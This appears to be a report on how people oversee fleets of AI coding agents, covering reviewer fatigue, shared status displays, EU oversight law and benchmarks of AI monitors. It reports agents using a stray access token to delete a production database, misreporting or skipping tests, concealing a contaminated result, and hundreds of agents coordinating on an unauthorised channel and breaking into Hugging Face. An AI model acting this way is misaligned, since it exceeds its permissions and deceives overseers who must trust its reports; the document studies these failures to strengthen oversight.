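The change of strategy therefore seems reasonable for someone who knows the work and keeps watching a single agent. It is much harder to defend when a developer runs five, because they can interrupt only the agent they are looking at. Anthropic calls supervision by interruption "fallible", since users must be attentive and technical enough to notice an agent going off course. It expects this kind of supervision to work much less well as people move to several agents.

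### How often an agent should ask

If every request uses up some attention, asking about everything may be less safe than asking about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of this trade-off. It has four main parts:

- a risk score from 0 to 100 for each action, from fixed rules or an AI model
- a threshold, with any action that scores at or above it going to a human reviewer and the rest running automatically
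- the load ℓ, which is the number of requests the reviewer has answered so far
- the capacity C, which is the number the reviewer can answer before attention begins to fail

The reviewer's reliability r, the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on the load:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request. Each further request lowers reliability by two percentage points, so it is 60% at the 45th request. From the 65th onwards it stays at 20%.

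A dangerous action can get through if the software scores its risk too low to trigger an approval request, or if the reviewer is too tired to catch it. Lowering the threshold for requests reduces the first kind of failure but increases the second.

Suppose the five agents take 100 risky-looking actions in a day, ten of them dangerous, and the developer's capacity is 25. If the software sends only the ten highest-scoring actions, and four of those are dangerous, the developer catches those four and the other six get through. If it sends 25, including seven dangerous ones, three get through. If it sends all 100, with the dangerous ones spread evenly through the day, between four and five get through. Sending more requests helps at first because the extra ones include dangerous actions, but later ones are mostly routine and use up attention the developer needs to catch the remaining dangerous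 ones.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions of the kind coding agents take:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The study used a formula instead of human reviewers, and the formula assumes that reliability falls as reviewers tire. The result therefore shows what would follow if people tired in this way, but it doesn't test whether they do. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a human trial. The percentages are not forecasts either, because Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, a far higher share than in ordinary work, and chose many of them because they were hard to judge.

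The shape of the curve also depends on the assumption that the reviewer catches every dangerous request at first. Anthropic's testers started out catching about 17% and fell to 5%. If developers at work perform similarly, the number of requests matters less than the model implies, because most dangerous requests get through either way, and making each request easier to judge would help more than sending fewer. The model also assumes that reviewers take no breaks, and a reviewer who recovers over lunch could handle more requests than the model predicts.

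Turan also had an AI model play three different reviewers and label which actions were dangerous. The three agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Real people might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but two overseers of the same fleet should probably settle such differences before requests arrive.

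In the model, capacity is per overseer, so five agents with one overseer share a capacity of 25 requests, or five each. A threshold that is sensible for one agent may therefore be far too low for five.

### Whether overseeing makes people worse at it

Turan's reviewer recovers by the next morning, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the harm lasts longer. It claims that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the work wears away the skills and attention it requires. The paper extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to AI agents, and some steps in its case are better supported than others.

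| Step | Evidence they cite | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Overseeing an agent takes more attention than people have | Studies and first-hand accounts of users facing long, fast-moving logs and repeated requests | Fairly direct |
| People under this load accept what the system proposes | Research on automation bias (accepting a wrong suggestion) and anchoring (agreeing more readily with an answer seen before forming one's own) | Strong, but much of it concerns other kinds of system |
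| Relying on AI weakens the skills needed to check it | Studies of lost skills and reduced critical thinking, and brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model | Indirect, since writing an essay is not overseeing an agent |
| Careless approvals make later agents harder to oversee | Research on models that flatter users and agents that conceal failures | A hypothesis |

The last step happens through training. Companies often train and evaluate AI systems on how people respond to them. When a tired overseer approves a plan because it reads smoothly, the company records the approval as a success. Training on such records favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The next overseer then finds less to question and approves even faster. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a company measures approvals and assumes they were careful.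 Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and cite no case of it in operation.

The third step most needs better evidence, because the claim about lasting harm rests on it. A break cures tiredness within a session but doesn't restore skills lost over months. A direct test of skill loss would plant errors in agents' work, count how many a group of developers caught, and repeat the count after they had overseen agents for six months. Mitchell and colleagues report no such test. They cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct because it passed its tests, but those habits would weaken oversight whether or not anyone's skills had declined.

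Their remedies go well beyond the approval gate, and some make people think before they answer. A developer could write down how the customer records should be matched before reading the agent's proposal, to avoid being anchored by it. The agent could finish a whole stage of the database move before presenting its changes, so that the developer judges related actions together instead of in 30 separate requests. At an important decision, the screen could prompt the developer to say what evidence would change their mind.

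Other remedies measure how attentive the overseer is. If a developer spends 20 seconds on each request in the morning and 3 seconds in the afternoon, but approves the same share throughout, the afternoon answers probably provide little oversight. A more direct check is to plant a known error, called a canary, in an agent's work and see whether the overseer catches it. An overseer who misses it can take a break or change tasks. Because this check doesn't rely on the overseer's own sense of how alert they are, it still works when their judgement has slipped.

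A third group of measures is organisational. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding volume of output alone. They can also ensure that whoever approves an action does not benefit from its approval. Most developers who run their own agents do not meet this last condition, because a developer who wants a payment page fixed by five o'clock also decides whether the fix is safe.

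Mitchell and colleagues did not test any of these remedies on people overseeing agents, and they acknowledge drawbacks. Timing people's answers is workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the records to judge performance. Once people know that quick approvals count against them, they can wait 20 seconds and approve without reading. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

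The paper answers three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as the work goes on, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to settle. The two tasks do differ, but it is still unclear whether people can adapt. The rise in interruptions among experienced users could be an early sign that some do.

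Another objection is that this is a tooling problem, which better explanations and logs will solve. That is partly right, but explanations can be wrong, can make people trust a system more than they should, and take up attention that is already short. Nor can any screen design prevent people from getting tired during a long session.

The third objection is that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. The replies are that nobody has shown such reliability, that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now, and that AI trained on people's preferences would inherit the judgement of tired raters.

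A fourth objection, based on Anthropic's experiment, is that a human may be the wrong approver for many requests. If software catches 89% of plainly dangerous commands and people catch 13.6%, a company could work on improving the software instead of making people more alert. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks, but only for things that need no judgement. The objection is strong for commands that are dangerous in any setting, but weaker for questions such as whether two customers who share an email address are the same person, because the answer depends on what the shop wants.

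### A right answer by the wrong method

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, looks at this second kind of problem in a computational biology laboratory. The scientists there were testing whether agents such as Claude Code could do ordinary laboratory tasks in a way that other scientists would accept. They examined the results and records after the agents finished, rather than watching them work.

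In one task, an agent had to use video data to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The accepted method is to average the data for each fly and then average across the group. The agent's results fell within the allowed margin, and the team at first thought the agent had succeeded. When they read through its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

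Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher warned of an error that is even harder to see. Some programming languages number video frames from zero and others from one, so an agent that passes data between them without adjusting for the difference shifts every label by one frame. The program still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible.

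An approval gate would probably have caught neither error. The agent would have asked to run an analysis script, which is harmless and which the scientists wanted it to do. The database agent could fail in the same way. If it lost 40 customer records and duplicated 40 others, the totals would match, and every command could look routine.

Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight requires knowing what the system can and cannot do, observing what it is doing, controlling how it works, and intervening in time. In the systems they observed, builders had put most effort into intervention and some into control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work, which would help overseers judge when to intervene.

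Showing people everything does not give them that knowledge. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read, to produce a one-line answer. The lead researcher in the laboratory relied on much less, a graph of the positions of a fly's left and right legs. The two lines rise and fall in turn when a fly walks, so the researcher could see at a glance whether the agent was analysing the right thing, but could not detect a shift of one frame.

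Giving an agent more instructions in advance reduces the need to intervene later, but it has drawbacks. The laboratory's scientists argued over how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. The agent had to fill any gaps with its own assumptions, but writing full guidance required the scientists to do much of the thinking themselves. In one small experiment, longer instructions slightly improved the agent's performance but made it cost more to run.

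This detailed evidence from one laboratory shows how such errors happen, but not how common they are. It also isn't independent support for Mitchell and colleagues, because Samir Passi co-wrote both works. Both say that employers who assign oversight must also provide the time, training and authority for it. Passi and Singh add that an organisation should decide beforehand who may stop an agent, withdraw its passwords or require it to redo the work. Otherwise, they warn, users become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they could not have prevented.

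### What European law expects of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or policing. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can do and where its limits lie
- monitor it and detect anomalies, faults and unexpected performance
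- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

An approval gate with a stop button partly meets the last two. The first four require awareness, mostly at levels 1 and 2, and no item on the list explicitly requires overseers to predict what the system will do next. Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules of this kind set out what overseers must be able to do, with little on whether they realistically can. The mention of automation bias illustrates the problem, because knowing about a bias does not remove it.

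These duties do not apply yet. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, a 2026 amendment left the oversight duties unchanged but postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the eight categories of use that the Act lists as high-risk. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The Act takes full effect that year, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. Article 14 would probably not cover the five agents working on the online shop, but it would cover an agent that screened the shop's job applicants.

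## What a shared operational picture of an agent fleet should contain

The AI Act requires that overseers be able to monitor a system and detect anomalies, but it does not specify what their screens should show. People who oversee the same agents together need a shared operational picture, which is a single display of the current situation that they all work from. Armed forces and emergency services call it a common operational picture, and they have found that people looking at the same display can still understand it differently.

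### The common operational picture

The US Department of Defense defined the common operational picture as "a single identical display of relevant information shared by more than one command", according to Nextgov's *Defense COPs out to UDOP* (2003). For a fire or flood, it is often a map with a checklist describing the response. It shows where the incident is, which crews and vehicles are available, and which requests for help are open.

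JESIP's *Common operating picture*, guidance for Britain's emergency services, bases the picture on three questions: what has happened and what people are doing about it, what that might mean, and what might happen in the future. The questions closely match Endsley's three levels.

Someone has to maintain the picture by collecting reports, reconciling those that disagree and removing outdated information. In the United States, a situation unit does this at large incidents. In Dutch field exercises, the police, fire, medical and municipal officers did it in meetings led by a field commander. The picture can also cover the responders themselves. *Between chaos and continuity* (2022), a doctoral thesis from Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, argues that including them lets an organisation keep adjusting its response network during an emergency.

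### The same facts with different meanings

For *The Common Operational Picture as Collective Sensemaking*, Wolbers and Boersma (2013) observed ten of these Dutch exercises and interviewed eight officers. They criticise the idea of the picture as an "information warehouse", from which people fetch facts that mean the same thing to everyone. They prefer to see it as a "trading zone", where professions negotiate what the facts mean and what to do about them.

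In one exercise, a man had opened the gas valve in his flat, and the officers had to decide how far back to keep people. The fire officer had once seen debris from an explosion in Amsterdam fly a long way, and chose 500 metres. The others accepted this at first. For the police, it meant closing off 25 times the area of a 100-metre circle, with too few people and side roads they could not reach by car. The 500-metre circle also contained a school and a railway. The officers later realised that the Amsterdam explosion had happened in a more open area, and that buildings here would stop much of the debris. In a similar exercise the next day, a police officer with expertise in explosives judged 100 metres enough.

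A 500-metre circle on a shared map would have looked the same to everyone and hidden this disagreement. The officers also needed to know why the fire officer had chosen that distance and what burden it would place on the police.

In another exercise, a gunman had taken a school class hostage. The medical officer asked how old the students were, because 12-year-olds need different treatment from 17-year-olds. The police officer did not know. The field commander answered "high school students", and the group moved on.

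Wolbers and Boersma studied fictional emergencies and selected the cases they describe because the negotiations in them were especially clear. Their study is good evidence that people can understand shared information differently, but it cannot show how often this happens or whether a better display would prevent it.

### Different views of the same data

One response to this criticism is to stop giving everyone an identical display. Nextgov reported that the Pentagon was already moving in 2003 to a "user-defined" picture, in which people select the information they need and then combine their views. Sõnaveeb's *COP*, an entry from an Estonian military term base, lists both a single identical display and a picture tailored to the user's requirements but based on common data.

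The National Academies committee also recommends tailoring displays to each role, to avoid overloading people, and letting them switch on a colleague's view. If a storm is coming, for example, an air operations officer normally sees which flights it will delay, and an army officer sees which supply vehicles it will hold up. Either can look at the other's view when their plans depend on each other.

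Tailored views reduce clutter, but people still have to talk to each other. In the gas exercise, a police view could have listed the roads inside the circle, and the fire officer could have checked it before choosing 500 metres. But the fire officer would first have had to realise that the distance was a problem for the police.

Overseers can also use different layouts, as long as they agree on what the words mean. If one overseer takes "finished" to mean that the agent has stopped and another takes it to mean that someone has checked its work, each may leave the checking to the other.

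### What overseers need to know

Designers can choose what to include in the picture by starting from the decisions the overseer has to make, as in a goal-directed task analysis. The list below is a proposal derived this way, and no experiment has tested it as a whole.

| Decision | What the overseer needs to know | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent should I look at now? | Each agent's task and state, and how long it has been in that state | 1 |
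| Is it getting anywhere? | The last step it completed | 1 |
| How much damage could it do? | Its permissions: everything it can change or delete | 1 |
| Can I rely on this row? | The age of the data | 1 |
| Is it doing what I asked? | Departures from its instructions or agreed plan | 2 |
| Can these agents carry on together? | Conflicts and dependencies between them | 2 |
| Are these problems separate? | Common causes | 2 |
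| Do I have to act now? | The next action that nobody can undo, and when it is due | 3 |
| Is it worth continuing? | Money and time used, and the likely total compared with the budget | 3 |
| Can I go to a meeting? | Expected finish, as a range | 3 |
| Whom should I ask? | Who is handling the agent | Team |
| Has someone already settled this? | What the team decided, and why | Team |

The shared picture should record why decisions were made, as the 500-metre circle shows. For example, a colleague who knows only that the database agent must not delete anything today cannot tell whether the rule still applies once circumstances change.

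The permissions entry has to include access the overseer did not mean to allow. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company. According to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when its credentials did not match. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. A display that listed only the permissions needed for the task would have made the agent look harmless.

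The deletion was also the agent's response to an unexpected problem, so a forecast based on its original plan would have missed it. Software therefore has to check for irreversible actions both when the agent plans them and when it attempts them, and hold them until a person has reviewed them.

### Twelve agents on one screen

Suppose the online shop now has 12 agents, and the developer oversees them with a colleague. At 14:20, the top of their shared screen shows two items that need a decision:

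| Agents | What is happening | What comes next | Handled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database | It has copied all the records, but the invoice agent still reads the old ones | It will delete the old records at about 14:26, which nobody can undo | Developer |
| Payment bug and discount codes | Both are changing the file that calculates the order total | The payment agent should finish between 14:35 and 14:50 | Developer and colleague |

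The other nine agents have one line each:

| Agent | State | Last completed step | Budget used | Expected finish | Handled by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Running | Read old customer records, 14:19 | 40% | 15:00–15:30 | Colleague |
| Tests | Running | Ran 212 tests, 14:18 | 55% | 14:30–14:40 | Developer |
| Code libraries | Waiting for test results, 6 min | Updated image library, 14:14 | 30% | 14:45–15:15 | Developer |
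| Slow search page | Running | Ruled out the search index, 13:52 | 85% | Unknown | Developer |
| Stock levels | Unknown, no data since 14:03 | Imported supplier list, 14:01 | 20% | Unknown | Colleague |
| Refund emails | Stopped, work not checked | Wrote new template, 14:11 | 35% | – | Colleague |
| Product photos | Running | Resized 300 photos, 14:19 | 60% | 14:30–14:35 | Colleague |
| Mobile layout | Running | Changed the menu, 14:16 | 25% | 15:00–16:00 | Colleague |
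| Translations | Running | Translated 40 pages, 14:20 | 70% | 14:25–14:30 | Colleague |

The developer pauses the database agent first, because only six minutes remain and a pause does little harm. They then confirm the problem by opening the delete command and the invoice agent's latest query, and record a decision: "Keep the old records until the invoice agent has switched to the new ones." The colleague handles the invoice agent and so will know when it has switched.

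The file conflict is less urgent. Developers normally keep earlier versions of their code, so the worst outcome is wasted time. The colleague pauses the discount agent until the payment agent has finished.

Once the top two items are settled, the developer looks at the agent working on the slow search page. That agent has used 85% of its budget and has completed nothing in the last 28 minutes. The stock agent's data is 17 minutes old, so the colleague checks whether the agent or the log feed has stopped.

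A display of 12 separate status cards would have shown the database, payment and discount agents as healthy, because none had reported an error. Software can easily detect the shared file by comparing file names. Detecting the danger to the invoices is harder, because it requires a record of what each agent reads as well as what it changes.

### Testing the list against real failures

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected failures that users had noticed themselves. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 6,623 accounts of agents carrying out a task in a way the user had not expected. They sorted these into 23 categories in seven groups, a taxonomy they call MANDATE. The table compares the groups with the list:

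| Group | Share of accounts | Example | What on the list could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Keeps running without making progress | Last completed step and budget |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignores an instruction or abandons the agreed plan | Departures from instructions |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports an action it never took | Nothing, if the display repeats the agent's report |
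| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | Does something drastic without asking | Permissions and next irreversible action |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Flatters the user or sounds too certain | Nothing |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals customers' names to an outsider | Permissions show the risk but not the leak |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Gets failing tests to "pass" by skipping them | Nothing, unless someone checks the work |

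The list covers most failures in three groups that make up 71.5% of the accounts. The comparison also suggests adding a record of data that an agent has sent outside the project. It suggests a row for every subagent as well, because one of the categories is agents that start unnecessary subagents or give them too much power.

These percentages do not show how often each failure happens. Mittal and colleagues also showed 73 experienced users written examples of the failures, and how often participants had encountered each kind did not correlate with how often it appeared on Reddit. Before showing the examples, the researchers asked participants to recall a failure, and the answers covered only 14 of the 23 categories. A display based only on what these users remembered would miss much of what goes wrong.

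Participants tended to rate the more severe failures as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 across the categories. They rated bypassing a security control 4.24 out of 5 for severity and considered it hard to notice. Excessive flattery was easy to notice, and 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it. The list can therefore omit flattery, which users will see anyway, but it needs to cover permissions even if few people report problems with them.

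Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and many were imagining failures they had never experienced. They also could not report failures they had never noticed, so such failures may be more common than their answers suggest.

### Agent transparency

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published a model of agent transparency, meaning how well a person can understand what an agent is doing and why. It adapts Endsley's levels to what an agent should show: its goals and current actions at level 1, its reasoning at level 2, and its predictions and uncertainty at level 3. The National Academies report similarly lists what people may need to know about an AI system, including its status, assignments, goals, progress, confidence, projected actions, ability to do the task, and the validity of its data. The committee proposed these as research topics, not as tested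 requirements.

Both lists concern what a person needs to know about one AI system, so neither includes a file that two agents are changing or an expired password that has stopped five agents. The list for agent fleets adds these but leaves out the agents' reasoning and confidence.

The shared picture should probably link each departure from the instructions to the agent's explanation for it, since most developers in the ParallelPilot experiment had trouble reconstructing an agent's reasons. That explanation is only the agent's own account, though, and may be inaccurate.

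An agent's track record, such as "18 of this agent's last 20 finished tasks passed an independent check", would be more useful than its stated confidence. Mittal and colleagues asked 17 people about stated confidence, and 13 had met agents that sounded more certain than they should have. Track records are also easier to compare between agents, because one agent's "fairly sure" may mean something different from another's.

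### Summaries and the evidence behind them

A display built from agents' own summaries is quick to produce and easy to fit on a screen, but it can mislead the overseer when a summary is wrong. One user in the Reddit accounts found that an agent had left one of 15 files unfinished after reporting that all of them were done.

A summary can mislead even when every detail in it is true. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to speed up a program and check its connection to an outside service. Codex correctly reported that all four connection checks had passed, but the checks had used a stored response, and the program had never contacted the service.

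Where possible, the display should use records other than the agent's own summary. The operating system can show whether an agent is running, the version history shows which files it changed, and the testing software shows which tests passed or were skipped. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes that the environment agents run in should automatically keep a journal of their activity. The agent's summary can appear beside these facts, labelled as its own.

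Each statement should also link to the exact command, test result or change that supports it, since a link to the whole log is little help. Mittal and colleagues suggest screenshots or short video replays as evidence of finished work. After an agent went beyond its task, one of their participants began routinely reading its changes instead of trusting its summary.

Overseers will not follow every link. Suppose the agents report 20 finished tasks in a day and two of the reports are false. An overseer who checks five at random has a 45% chance of finding at least one of them. Over several weeks, such checks show roughly how often the agents' reports are wrong, but they will often miss a particular error. The overseer should therefore always check the evidence before an irreversible action and use random checks for the rest.

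### How software can choose what to show

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that oversight of conventional programs centres on commands, whereas oversight of agents is about allocating attention. With 12 agents, software has to do some of this allocation, because the two overseers cannot read everything. A simple rule is to show an item when

p × L > c

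where p is the chance that something is wrong, L is the time that would be lost if nobody looked, and c is the time it takes to look. With invented numbers for the online shop:

| Item | p | L | p × L | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of the old customer records | 5% | 40 hours | 2 hours | 5 minutes |
| Two agents changing one file | 50% | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Finished translations | 10% | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 5 minutes |

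The first two items should appear at the top of the screen, and the translations can wait for a random check. The deletion comes first even though it is much less likely to be a mistake. Even if its chance of being wrong were only 0.5%, the expected loss would be 12 minutes, enough to justify checking it. For irreversible actions, the software therefore only has to detect that the command deletes something valuable, and doesn't need a good estimate of p.

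Decisions such as merging customers who share an email address are much harder to detect, because no single command looks dangerous. Developers can use a second AI model to monitor for such decisions, but it may miss them or raise false alarms.

### How much the monitors miss

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to test how well AI monitors find decisions that a user should check. It has three test sets of 100 examples each:

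- **SpecGAP** starts with a detailed description of a program and removes several requirements. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the shortened description no longer covers.
- **SilentSwap** leaves the description alone and changes five behaviours in the code. The program still passes its existing tests.
- **FeedbackTrace** uses real sessions from SWE-chat in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees the session up to that objection and has to identify the decision.

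The researchers also organise the evidence in what they call an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. Their software groups log entries into behaviours, each linking a request, an action and a response. For the database agent, one behaviour might link the request "move all customers", the command that merged matching email addresses, and the agent's report that the move was complete. The software then groups behaviours by task and connects related groups. It follows fixed rules without using an AI model, and every entry keeps a link to its source. For code, each behaviour instead links a condition, an operation and a result.

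Eight AI models did the tests with the original material and again with the graph. The table shows their average scores, from 0 to 1, and the highest score any model achieved with the graph:

| Test set | What the monitor had to do | Without graph | With graph | Best with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Identify the missing requirements | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| SpecGAP | Find the relevant code | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
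| SilentSwap | Explain what had changed | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| SilentSwap | Find the changed code | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| FeedbackTrace | Identify the decision | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| FeedbackTrace | Cite at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The graph helped monitors find evidence more than it helped them understand it, especially in SilentSwap. With RepoGraph, an existing method of organising code, seven of the eight models did worse at identifying missing requirements than they had with the original material.

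For three of the models, the average share of FeedbackTrace examples with correct evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. The graph raised the share in the longest third to about 53%.

Sun and colleagues also examined why those three models still failed with the graph. In FeedbackTrace, each model failed to fully identify between 55 and 66 of the 100 decisions, depending on the model and on which of two AI judges scored the answers. In every failure, the monitor had been shown the relevant evidence, so showing it more of the log would not have solved the problem.

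In the main FeedbackTrace test, the models could rely on every session containing a decision worth checking. A monitor in real use cannot, so a separate test used 50 sessions that needed a user's attention and 50 that did not. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions that needed attention but also 84% of those that did not. GLM-5.3 had a much lower false alarm rate, 16%, but caught only 54% of the sessions that needed attention.

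Suppose the two overseers' agents complete 100 sessions, ten of which need attention. Luna would flag about nine of the ten and 76 others, so the overseers might as well read all 100. GLM-5.3 would flag about five of the ten and 14 others, which would save the overseers most of the reading but leave them unaware of nearly half the problems.

These scores measure only the monitors. It would take an experiment with the human overseers who use them to show whether the graph improves their situational awareness.

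### What current coding tools show

According to Mittal and colleagues, coding tools such as GitHub Copilot increasingly show an agent's actions, its use of other software and the files it has changed. This provides much of the level 1 information and a path back to the evidence. But the tools list actions in chronological order, so the user has to work out which ones mattered for the task. Mittal and colleagues would organise them by goal and show updates at the points where the user might want to step in. They also suggest a dry run before consequential tasks, so that the user can correct the agent's interpretation.

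As described, ParallelPilot's dashboard already arranges the agents' work by task, but it doesn't show permissions or the next irreversible action.

Sun and colleagues added level 2 information to Codex with automatic reviews. One runs after Codex reads a plan and before it starts work, to look for important choices that the user has not made. Others run before Codex reports back, for example if a tool has failed or Codex has worked for more than five minutes. They check whether Codex changed its approach and whether the evidence supports its conclusion.

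Codex did five research tasks twice, once with the reviews and once without. With the reviews, it disclosed the main problem in all five. In one task, it discovered that 8 of 80 extra training examples came from the test data, and rejected a result that had looked like an improvement. Without the reviews, it recommended that result and did not mention the problem. These runs illustrate how the reviews can help, but five tasks chosen to suit the reviews can't show how often they work. Codex also reviewed its own work, so a misunderstanding could affect both the work and the review.

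### Fleets of thousands

A table with one row per agent is useless for a fleet of 10,000. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that human oversight works only for a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten". He thinks that beyond that, no person or group can keep track of what the agents are doing, and that large swarms should be illegal.

He describes a test in which OpenAI ran 1,200 agents that were supposed to work individually. The agents exchanged 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. He also mentions a group of about 10,000 OpenAI agents that solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics. OpenAI could not rule out that the agents had accessed the data of a researcher who was close to a solution.

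Davenport gives no measurement to support the figure of ten, and the right number must depend on the work. One person may struggle with three agents on difficult tasks, while a swarm commander directed about a hundred robots by giving orders to groups, without following each robot. The argument for an aggregate dashboard, which shows totals and patterns for the whole fleet, is that people overseeing thousands of agents do not have to follow each one either. For example, a map of waiting robotaxis can reveal a power cut that nobody would recognise from a single car.

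The Hugging Face incident supports both sides. If each overseer watched ten agents, 1,200 agents would need 120 overseers, and each overseer might see only a few odd messages. A dashboard that counted messages between agents would have shown thousands where there should have been none. But someone would have had to think of counting them beforehand, and to include a channel that the agents were not supposed to have.

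Totals can also hide a single serious failure. If one agent in 10,000 deletes a customer database, a dashboard might still show 99.99% of the agents working normally. An aggregate view therefore needs a separate list of exceptions, such as irreversible actions, unusual permissions and data sent outside the organization.

If today's monitors had to find every decision worth checking, they would make that list too long. If each of 10,000 agents completed one session a day and nearly all the sessions were fine, GLM-5.3's false alarm rate of 16% would produce about 1,600 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 133 hours, a full day's work for about 17 people, and the monitor would still miss nearly half of the real problems. The rate would have to fall to 1% to limit false alarms to 100 a day, which one person could review in about eight hours.

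Fixed rules can keep the list shorter by flagging only certain actions, such as deleting a database. They also work better if few agents can take those actions. If only 20 of the 10,000 agents can delete customer data, the overseers can see all 20 on one screen and rely on totals for the rest. This setup would not have caught the message board, but it would limit how much harm most of the agents could do before anyone noticed.
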